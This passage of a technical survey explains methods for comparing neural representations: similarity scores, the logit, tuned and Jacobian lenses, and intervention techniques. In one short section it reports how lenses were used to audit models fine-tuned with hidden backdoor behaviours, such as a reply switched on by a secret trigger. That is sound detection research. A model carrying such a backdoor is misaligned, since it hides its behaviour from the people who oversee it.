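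The overlap expected by chance is about k/(N − 1). With ten neighbours, that is 0.005 for 2,048 inputs but 0.1 for 101, so raw overlaps from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. *Information imbalance* avoids this problem. It finds each input's nearest neighbour in one space, takes that neighbour's rank by distance in the other space, and scales the average rank so that unrelated spaces score about 1 and well-matched spaces score near 0. The score can depend on which space is used first, because one space may separate inputs that the other places close together.

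*Cross-probing* trains a probe on X and applies it to Y without refitting. It directly tests coordinate alignment and requires the two spaces to have the same number of dimensions. A rotation of one space relative to the other can ruin the probe's performance, while changes in directions the probe does not use have no effect.

The table gives all of these scores for two changes to network A. The first is the quarter turn that produces network B, and the second multiplies A's first unit by ten.

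| Score | What leaves it unchanged | A and B | A and A with its first unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling, anything that keeps the order of distances | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes with scaling, share of variance explained | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Linear regression, share of variance explained | Any invertible linear map of the source | 1.00 | 1.00 |
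| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps the neighbour lists | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of A's probe for z | Changes in directions the probe ignores | 50% | 100% |

In the last column, the scores run from 0.60 to 1.00 for the same pair of networks, and none of them is mistaken.

### Shared geometry without shared directions

Much recent interest in these scores comes from the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the proposal that models trained on very different data converge on a shared representation of reality. The strength of the evidence for it depends partly on which score is used. Gröger, Wen and Brbic (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater width and depth inflate global scores such as CKA. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which inputs were paired, recomputed the score each time, and counted only scores well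 above the shuffled ones. After the correction, local neighbourhoods still agreed, but most of the evidence from global scores disappeared.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how such agreement could arise and why it need not involve shared directions. They invented pairs of languages in which a tree of hidden symbols generates each 16-token sentence. The two languages in a pair share the rules at the top of the tree, which stand for meaning, but differ in the rules and symbols at the bottom, which stand for vocabulary and local grammar. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. The researchers then trained small transformers to predict the next token in both languages.

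Translated sentences had dissimilar neighbourhoods in the early layers and near the output, and more similar ones in the middle. For these languages, one can derive the best possible way to predict the next token. It works up the tree from the observed tokens to the hidden symbols, then back down to the next token. The middle steps handle symbols the languages share, while the first and last steps handle symbols specific to each language. Two transformers trained separately, one per language, showed the same pattern. Neighbourhoods matched better when the languages shared more rules and when the models had seen more data.

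Doshi and colleagues also built theoretical networks that carry out this computation exactly. They gave each language its own set of dimensions, so no direction can serve both languages. Yet the networks' neighbourhood scores closely track those of the trained transformers. Two sets of activations can therefore be geometrically similar without any coordinate alignment.

To see when coordinate alignment does appear, they trained linear probes to read a shared hidden symbol from sentences in one language and tested them on the other. When the model's training data never mixed the languages, the probes transferred poorly, however much data the model saw. They transferred better once the researchers replaced some phrases in that data with their counterparts in the other language (code-switching). The amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the rate of replacement, so transfer seems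 to depend on the number of mixed examples.

These were artificial languages with no tokens in common. Real languages share names, numerals and loanwords, so a multilingual corpus probably always contains some cross-lingual signal. One prediction of the theory did hold in pretrained models. Because the residual stream carries earlier results forward, a middle layer still contains much that is specific to one language. Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer whatever a linear map could predict from the layer before. At most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, what remained was more similar across translations than the raw activations were.

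### Three tests on monolingual models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on the same Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on a single language. They compared nine languages in all 36 pairings. The models share an architecture but no parameters or training text, and an audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' corpora.

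The correlational test was linear CKA on translated sentences. On one set of translations, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation. Shuffling keeps the same architectures and sentences, so the gap must come from the pairing. Grammatically similar languages tended to score higher, with English and French at 0.81 and Chinese and Arabic at 0.64. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences, so Goldfish's shared design is unlikely to explain the result.

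CKA shows that the spaces have similar shapes but does not provide a map between them. To test whether such a map could be built, Zhou and colleagues fitted a Procrustes rotation to about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences, applied it to new sentences, and checked whether the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation. It did for 88.7% of sentences, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. CKA was 0.713 in both cases because rotation doesn't change it.

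An unrestricted linear map got closer to the target activations on average than the rotation did (a squared error of 0.439 against 0.689), but it retrieved the right sentence less often, 81.4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it distorts the angles on which retrieval depends. For four language pairs at the eighth of twelve layers, the rotation still left an error 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Most of that error lay outside the ten directions in which the target varies most, so the two spaces match roughly along their main directions and much less well elsewhere.

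A rotation could also retrieve translations using features that the receiving model doesn't use. The causal test was meant to rule this out. The researchers give the English model the prompt "The capital of France is" and the German model the equivalent prompt about another country. They take the English activation at "France", rotate it, and put it in place of the German activation at the other country's name, from some starting layer to the last. They check whether "Paris" becomes more probable in the German model.

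| What replaces the German activation | Cases in which the new country's capital became more probable |
|---|---|
| The German model's own activation for that country | 98% |
| The rotated English activation | 85% |
| A random vector with the statistics of English activations | about 50% |
| The English activation without rotation | clearly below 50% |

The rotation was learned from whole sentences, with no further training on capitals, so its success here is fairly strong evidence that the German model can use the information in the rotated activation. Across five target languages, the success rate was between 66% and 85%.

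Zhou and colleagues overstate their result when they say the German prediction flips in 85% of cases. Their measure counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even if it does not become the top answer. They also chose the starting layer for each language to give good results. With a fixed starting layer, the German figure was 79.7%, still far above the 48.5% for random vectors. The chance level is not 50% for every kind of fact. When the answer was a country's continent, random vectors succeeded in only 5.3% of cases, so the rotated activation's 53.3% was well above chance.

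The paper's title describes alignment without joint training, while Doshi and colleagues report that coordinate alignment needs mixed-language data. These results are compatible because the monolingual models have similar geometry but different coordinates, as the 0.2% retrieval rate and the failure of unrotated activations both show. Aligning the coordinates still requires a cross-lingual signal, but the translated sentences used to fit the rotation provide it after training.

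### What a good match can hide

The scores based on distances don't depend on what each individual unit responds to. Rotating network A's activations by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to a mixture of x and z instead of only one. RSA, CKA and Procrustes all still give a perfect 1 when comparing the original with the rotated version.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (ICML workshop, 2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues showed that this also matters in trained networks. They trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, and for half of them they added a term to the training objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of images correctly. The researchers compared 20 networks of each kind with ordinary baseline networks.

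| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, share of variance explained | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of the units' organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The fourth row uses the measure that Bertram and colleagues propose, which treats each unit as a point located by its responses to all the images and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds of points. The specialised networks also routed information through pathways that were more specific to one digit. The difference under blur is small, but it shows that the two designs behave differently on unfamiliar images.

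Small groups of units can also produce a high score. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of neurons came close to the maximum on all the scores they tested. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5% was enough. A match between a model and a brain area is therefore weak evidence of what most of the neurons are doing.

Flexible fitting causes a different problem. Researchers who compare vision models with people often fit a linear map from each model's activations to human judgements and conclude that the model with the best predictions is the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure finds the right model when the answer is known. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one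 out. Then they used one fitted model to generate artificial judgements, with as much random variation as people show, and tested how well all 20 models predicted them. If the procedure works, the model that generated the judgements should predict them best.

The model that generated the data ranked first less than 80% of the time, even with 4.2 million artificial judgements to train on. With 100,000, which is closer to a typical experiment, it ranked first less than half the time. The errors were systematic, and one model repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. The likely reason is that a free linear map reshapes each model's geometry so much that the models become hard to tell apart. Less flexible maps made the true model easier to identify but predicted the human judgements less well.

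Avitan and Golan caution that their figures apply to behavioural data and to this set of models, and that the problem could be milder or worse for brain recordings. Their test was also easier than real research in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, which would not be the case if the data came from people.

### Testing similarity by exchanging activations

One response to these problems is to call two networks similar only if each can use the other's activations. An older method of this kind, *model stitching*, trains a map from one network's activations to the other's and checks whether the second network still performs the task. Grant (2025) argues in *Model Alignment Search* that stitching is too lenient, because the map may rely on information that the first network contains but never uses. Stitching also works in only one direction, and because it replaces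 the whole activation, it only has to find one activation that works for each output.

Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns a rotation for each network, with a scaling factor, so that the information the network uses falls in the first few dimensions. It then swaps only those dimensions:

h₁(new) = Q₁⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q₁h₁ + D Q₂h₂ ]

Here h₁ and h₂ are activations from the two networks, Q₁ and Q₂ are their rotations, and D keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the rest to zero. The formula combines the chosen part of h₂ with the remainder of h₁ and rotates the result back so that the first network can continue from it. Suppose both networks have learned to count the objects in a sequence and then produce that many response tokens. If h₂ comes from a sequence with three objects and h₁ from one with five, the first network should produce three tokens. Training adjusts the rotations so that such swaps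 succeed within each network and in both directions between them. The final score is the success rate in the worst direction.

On this counting task, MAS and the geometric scores disagreed in both directions. For two recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights, RSA was low at the input layer although the activations were interchangeable. This was partly due to the ranking step in Spearman correlation, since Pearson correlation gave a value near the maximum. RSA and CKA suggested considerable similarity between the hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer, but swaps between them mostly failed. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its state, while the transformer recomputes the count at every step, so changing the transformer's state at one step has little lasting effect.

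Both networks may still arrange the numbers in a similar way, as the geometric scores indicate, but that failure shows that the arrangement plays a different role in each. MAS can also test one kind of information at a time. Recurrent networks were trained to report the count, the count rounded to a multiple of three, or the count's remainder after division by four. Each had a number that one could swap within the network, but these numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks.

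Most of the evidence comes from small networks and counting tasks. Grant also tried the method on toxic and non-toxic versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Exchanging activations worked better between toxic versions than between toxic and non-toxic ones, but worked no better between non-toxic versions than between mixed pairs. MAS can't guarantee that the swapped dimensions contain only information the networks use, and its standard form requires changing activations in both systems, which researchers can rarely do in a brain. A variant can use recordings alone for one system, but its results are hard to check without also changing activations in that system.

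### When geometry is enough

If a researcher claims only that two systems arrange the same inputs in similar ways, an RSA or CKA score with a shuffled baseline is adequate evidence. Both measures ignore rotation, which is an advantage here because the coordinates of separately trained networks are arbitrary. Bertram and colleagues say explicitly that their results limit what RSA and CKA can support but do not invalidate the methods.

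Geometry is also related to what one can read from activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear decoders for the two systems agree, given a particular penalty on the decoders' weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the related point that choosing which transformations to ignore amounts to choosing a family of probes, as in the definition of usable information. CKA's greater weighting of high-variance directions then seems less arbitrary, because those directions are also the easiest to use for a decoder with a penalty on large weights. But this only describes what a decoder could read, and the network's later layers may read something else.

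Similarity scores can help distinguish algorithms if one compares many versions of each network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of a network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. They check whether the network is more similar to its own variant than to a second network. The score is 1 if this is true about half the time, as expected when the two networks use the same algorithm, and 0 if it is always true.

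Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the six hand-written algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva also compared language models on a task that requires working out which of two people received something. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which traced different mechanisms in the two families, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models. The method depends on causal evidence before it compares any geometry, because the researchers first have to intervene on the network to learn which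 components can safely be altered.

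## Alignment with the output vocabulary: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Researchers can also compare two layers of the same model. The final layer is a convenient reference because the model already has a readout for it, the unembedding, which works much like a probe with tens of thousands of labels, one per token. Lenses measure output alignment by applying the unembedding to an earlier activation. The three main lenses differ in what they do to the activation first.

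### The logit lens

The oldest lens leaves the activation as it is:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the activation at some layer, W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It amounts to cross-probing between two layers, with the unembedding as the probe.

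On GPT-2, a model with 48 layers, the lens often produced sensible guesses from the middle layers. In a passage that reads "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model", the token after "aut" is "oregressive". The top guess at an intermediate layer was "oreceptor", and later layers moved to the right answer. According to the post, the lens works because layers only add to the residual stream, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer, but nothing guarantees this. The post notes that each layer could rotate the activations before doing anything else, and the model would compute the same thing while the lens returned nonsense.

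The logit lens estimates how compatible an activation is with the final layer's coordinates. It gives the output the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows this by setting the later updates to zero.

For some models that assumption is badly wrong. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token. They also measured the lens's bias by averaging the probability it gives each token over a large amount of text and comparing these averages with the final layer's. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared,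 with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. When the bias is as large as in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a change in the top token between two layers may reflect the lens more than a change in the model's prediction.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to fit a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

The vector b approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into the final ones. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b on ordinary text to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from the model's distribution using a code designed for the lens's.

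The tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens and predicted better at every layer of the Pythia models. A correction fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, but it worked less well when the two layers' activations varied along different directions (the rank correlation between similarity and the loss from transferring was −0.78). This supports the idea that the coordinates drift gradually with depth.

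The tuned lens estimates how well one can predict the model's final answer from the activation. This is usable information in the earlier sense, with the model's own next token as the label and affine maps followed by the unembedding as the family of probes. The tuned lens is therefore a probe, and like other probes it can rely on mere correlates of what it predicts. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions that most affected the lens and removing them from the model's activations. Those directions also tended to matter disproportionately to the model's output, which makes reliance on mere correlates less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

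A more serious problem for interpretability is that the tuned lens can skip steps. Suppose a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and it works out "spider" before "eight". Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's final output, "eight", as early as possible, and never for showing "spider". This is useful for predicting the output, but even a perfectly fitted lens could miss the intermediate step completely. The Jacobian lens paper reports that this happens on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and that the tuned lens is less useful than the logit lens for studying them.

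### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of small change in one input number. Here the inputs are the entries of the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the outputs are the entries of the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′. The lens uses the average of these tables:

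J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ)h))

To compute J, researchers run the model on a prompt, backpropagate from each entry of the final activation to every earlier layer, and average the resulting derivatives over positions. Gurnee and colleagues then average over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. After that, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication. The details of the average can vary. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the reference code sums over later positions and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their statistics are unusual.

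When J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens, and the two agree closely in the last few layers because J is close to the identity there. J is computed from the network's own operations, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match a target.

Each token also gets its own direction at each layer. With u_w for the token's unembedding vector and Γ for the fixed gains in the final normalisation, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction as

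d(w) = JᵀΓᵀu_w

The dot product of d(w) with the activation gives the token's score, up to a positive factor that is the same for every token and so doesn't affect the ranking. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a small push along d(w) raises the token's score faster, averaged over contexts, than an equal push along any other direction, because averaging the slopes across contexts gives the slope of the average score.

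The lens therefore estimates an average first-order effect on the model's output, at the current point in the text or later. "First-order" means that the lens measures the effect of a tiny change and assumes that larger changes have proportionally larger effects. A high score for "spider" means that the activation points in a direction that generally promotes "spider". Testing whether it does so on a particular prompt requires an intervention.

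### Two units that change places

The lenses give different results after a small change to the two-unit network A, whose activation is (x, z). An added layer swaps the two units, giving (z, x), and the output is still twice the first unit, which is now 2z. In a residual network, the layer can do this by adding (z − x, x − z) to the stream. The unembedding is the row (2, 0), and we can omit normalisation.

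Before the swap, the logit lens multiplies (2, 0) by (x, z) and gets 2x. When x is 1 and z is −1, it returns 2, but the network outputs −2. The Jacobian of the swap is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) for every input, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The Jacobian lens multiplies this matrix by (x, z) to get (z, x), then multiplies (2, 0) by the result and correctly returns 2z. A probe at this layer would recover x and z equally well.

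The tuned lens also gets this case right because it can learn the swap from data. It differs from the Jacobian lens under some further changes.

| What happens after the activation (x, z) | Output | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further layer | 2x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Swap | 2z | 2x | 2z | 2z |
| Swap, then 3 added to the first unit | 2z + 6 | 2x | 2z + 6 | 2z |
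| Swap, but x always equals z in the text used for fitting | 2z | 2x | Undetermined: 2x, 2z and x + z all fit | 2z |
| Swap, with the sign of z reversed in half of all contexts | 2z or −2z | 2x | 0 | 0 |

The added constant appears only in the tuned lens, which is fitted to predict the output. The Jacobian lens measures how the output varies with the activation, which a constant doesn't affect. In the fourth row, the two units are always equal, so no amount of data would let the tuned lens distinguish which one the network uses. The Jacobian lens doesn't depend on whether the units are equal.

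Both methods fail in the last row. Suppose an earlier word, such as "not", decides the sign, and attention brings in this information only at the swapping layer. The slope of the output with respect to z is then +2 in half the contexts and −2 in the other half, so the average is 0, even though flipping z changes the output on every prompt.

### What the average leaves out

The main theoretical question about the Jacobian lens is how closely real models resemble that last row. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show for four open models that the average and individual Jacobians stretch activations by visibly different amounts. This is consistent with the result about average slopes, because a direction can be exactly right on average and wrong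 in every individual context.

They split the strength of the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final activations. The other two run from 0 to 1. The second measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and the third, ρ_c, measures how consistent it is across contexts. In the last row of the table, ρ_c is 0 for z. If the sign of the effect were reversed in a quarter of contexts, ρ_c would be 0.5 and the lens would return z instead of 2z.

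The lens should therefore pick up lasting information, such as a document's topic, more easily than information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues tested the formula on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, where they could control how long a hidden state lasted, how fast it changed, and how often another token reversed its meaning. The lens ranked the hidden states in the predicted order almost every time, though the fit was looser for reversals. In one case where ρ_c should have been 0, it was much higher in the transformers, perhaps because they had learned to handle the reversal in a way that depends less on context. If large models do the same, averaging would lose less than the table suggests, but the evidence so far comes from toy models.

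Several groups have tried to improve the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' size, treats the rest as noise, and proposes averaging only over the pairs with the largest Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each. It then weights the clusters by how well the combined lens names the intermediate step in tasks where that step is known.

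Petrowitsch and colleagues compared how well the logit, Jacobian and J++-lenses reveal hidden behaviours fine-tuned into the model Qwen3.5-4B, such as a fixed reply that a secret trigger switches on. They took the directions that fine-tuning had most strongly added to the model's weights, decoded them with each lens, and recorded how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens. When they combined the layers into one list, the Jacobian lens was rarely better, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings.

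That looks like good evidence that correcting the coordinates helps and that noise in the plain average makes the results worse, but this may not hold for every use of a lens. When the researchers decoded differences in activations instead of weights, both Jacobian-based lenses gave mixed results.

### Why a blank reading is weak evidence

A lens can miss a concept that the model is representing for many reasons, so not finding a concept with a lens doesn't show that the model isn't representing it.

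A Jacobian lens reading may be uninformative because the layer is too early. In roughly the first third of the layers in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the lens returned mostly noise. According to Barez and colleagues, its readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and after that they converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know why the early layers look empty. Those layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that the lens misses because it averages across so many later layers.

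All three lenses score individual vocabulary items, but a concept may span several tokens. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot", which could also begin "photograph". They tested the Jacobian lens on 126 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The lens usually found the one-token concepts but did much worse on longer ones.

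Their partial fix, the *template lens*, has a language model write passages that lead up to a given word and stop just before it. The average activation at the end of those passages, compared with the averages for other words, gives a direction for the whole word. The method worked about equally well for words of every length. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes returned the final answer instead of an intermediate step, and it needs a list of words chosen beforehand.

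A model may also represent and use information without becoming more likely to output the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for verb tense and removed the part of it that a few Jacobian-lens directions could express. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, and "past" was again not among the top tokens. This makes sense given what the lens estimates, because representing a story as past tense leads a model to output "walked" and "was", but hardly ever "past".

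Finally, the researcher may be looking at the wrong position or at too short a list of tokens. In the logit lens post, GPT-2 processes a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". Just before the second "plasma", the word ranks low until the last few layers, but at the *first* "plasma" it keeps a fairly high rank through much of the network. Later layers could presumably retrieve it from that position. A table of only the top tokens would often miss it there, because other tokens rank higher.

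A blank reading can still be informative if the lens reliably shows the concept on similar prompts, at the same layer and position. The concept's absence then indicates that its alignment with the output is different on this prompt, though a probe trained at the same site could still detect it.

### The advantage of not needing labels

Despite these complaints, lenses have an important advantage over probes. A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought of and collected labelled examples for, whereas a lens scores the whole vocabulary at once without needing labels. The logit lens needs no fitting, the tuned lens is trained on the model's own outputs, and the Jacobian lens needs only ordinary text. Lenses are therefore especially useful to an auditor who doesn't know what might be hidden in a model, because they can turn up a word that nobody would have thought to test for.

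The reply seems right about discovery, but it is less convincing when lenses are used as measurements, because they still depend on labels in other ways. The vocabulary is a fixed list of labels, chosen to compress text efficiently rather than to name concepts. The J++-lens needs tasks with known intermediate steps, and the template lens needs its word list. Somebody also has to decide what twenty tokens have in common, and may see a pattern that isn't there.

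Petrowitsch and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. For each model with a hidden behaviour, they trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. In one case, the lens returned words about refusing requests, which looked like a trace of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Comparison with the control model showed that the words were not evidence of a backdoor.

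## Access for computation: what later layers use

A control model is one check on a lens reading. A more direct check, which works for any readout, is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A network *uses* a variable at a site if changing the variable's value in the activation there changes the output to match the new value. For example, changing the country from France to Spain should change "Paris" to "Madrid", and a change to gibberish would not count as use.

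Every intervention discussed here keeps the weights and the prompt the same, and the later layers recompute from the altered activation. The methods differ in what else they hold fixed.

### Five kinds of intervention

*Ablation* removes part of an activation. To remove the component along a direction v, one computes

h_new = h − α(v·h)v

where α = 1 removes all of the component and α = 0.5 removes half. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Researchers also ablate whole neurons, attention heads or layers, usually by setting their output to zero or to its average.

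*Concept removal* targets a variable instead of a direction chosen in advance. In amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers find the directions from which linear probes can read a property, delete them, and compare the model's predictions before and after. The deletion is meant to hold every other property fixed, but it only guarantees that the remaining directions are unchanged, which is why Harding objected to this kind of deletion. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) recounts Elazar and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the model's behaviour depends on the property.

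*Activation patching* copies an activation from a source run into the same site of a target run, while every other position at that layer keeps its target value. The patch carries over every difference between the two runs at that site, so researchers choose pairs of inputs that differ in a single variable.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector αv to the activation. Like ablation, it changes only the component along v. The size of α need not match the values the model normally produces, so strong steering can push an activation far outside its usual range.

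*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which direction to swap. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, and works out what it would output on a base input if one of its variables took the value from a source input. The network then runs on the base input with

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

so the activation keeps everything about the base input except its component along v. Gradient descent adjusts v until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. When the variable needs several directions, DAS learns a rotation and swaps several coordinates. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the network's answer and the prediction agree, ideally measured on pairs not used in training.

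Network B from the earlier example has the activation (−z, x) and outputs twice its first unit. When x and z are both 1, the activation is (−1, 1) and the output is −2. In the table, the source input has x and z both equal to −1, so its activation is (1, −1).

| Intervention on network B | Held fixed at this site | New activation | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the first unit | Second unit | (0, 1) | 0 |
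| Remove what linear probes use to read z | Second unit | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Patch the whole activation | Nothing | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Steer by adding (3, 0) | Second unit | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Swap along (1, 0), as DAS does | Second unit | (1, 1) | 2 |

Network B never outputs 0 or 4 by itself, so ablation and steering show that the first unit matters but give less evidence of how the network normally uses it. Patching gives a natural output but changes x along with z. Only the swap changes z alone and leaves the network in a state that occurs naturally. For the algorithm "output −2z", the swap's interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

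### Necessity, sufficiency and influence

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if putting it into a run that lacks the behaviour produces it. Both properties depend on the rest of the run. For example, suppose two attention heads both carry the name of a city, and the model answers correctly if either one does. Removing one head leaves the answer correct, so neither is necessary, but restoring either one to a run that lacks both repairs the answer, so each is sufficient. If the model instead needs both heads, each is necessary and neither is sufficient, because removing either one breaks the answer and restoring only one does not repair it.

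*Influence* is weaker than both. It means only that changing the component changes the output in some way. A large enough push in a random direction will also change the output, so a good intervention study compares its direction with random ones and checks that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

Ablation mainly tests whether a site is necessary, so it can miss information that the network uses when a backup pathway compensates. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a "hydra effect" in language models, in which later components compensate for damage to earlier ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, treat this as a complication for any method that reasons about downstream effects. If ablating a site has no effect, the network may not use the information there, or it may have another copy. Ablating the suspected copies together is a better test, but it requires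 knowing where they are.

### Comparing used with available information

It would be convenient to have one number for how much of its information a model uses. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, propose the ratio

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the correct value, H is the activation at the position where the model answers, and Y is the answer it chooses. The model computes Y from H, so by the data-processing inequality η lies between 0 and 1. For the variable z, η is 0 in network A and 1 in network B.

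Karim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign one of about 50 words to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with stretches of filler in between, and then ask for KEY1. With 256 filler tokens in each stretch, the model ranked the right word above the other candidates on 25.5% of prompts. But when it output a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

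Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. If there are M equally likely values and the error rate is ε, then

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. For the model, with M = 50 and ε = 0.745, the bound is 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats. The same expression for the probe, with ε = 0.261, gives 3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 = 2.322 nats. Dividing one by the other gives 0.19, so the model's answers seem to use about a fifth of what a linear probe could read.

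That figure is only a rough guide. Karim and colleagues call the 2.32 nats a proxy, not a formal bound, because the probe's accuracy comes from error trials alone, where the 50 words may no longer be equally likely. Dividing one lower bound by another doesn't give a bound on η either. But their main claim doesn't require the exact ratio. If a probe's predictions carry more information about the right word than the model's answers do, the model must be leaving some of its information unused.

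The denominator also has the problem that made mutual information unhelpful as a measure of representation. It usually equals the entropy of V, so η measures only how informative the answers are. Usable information is a better denominator, but the ratio can then exceed 1. For example, a network that computes xz from the activation (x, z) uses a full bit about whether the signs of x and z match, although linear probes can read none of it.

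The numerator measures correlation, not causation. If x and z agree on every test input, network A's output carries a full bit about z even though A ignores the unit that holds z. Karim and colleagues therefore also patched activations from runs where the model answered correctly into runs where it made a mistake. In three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right word, and late MLPs tended to corrupt it.

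### Readable but unused, used but hard to read

A vision transformer has a token for each patch of the image and another, called CLS, from which the classifier reads its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. They then compared what linear probes could read from each kind of token with the effect of patching its activations.

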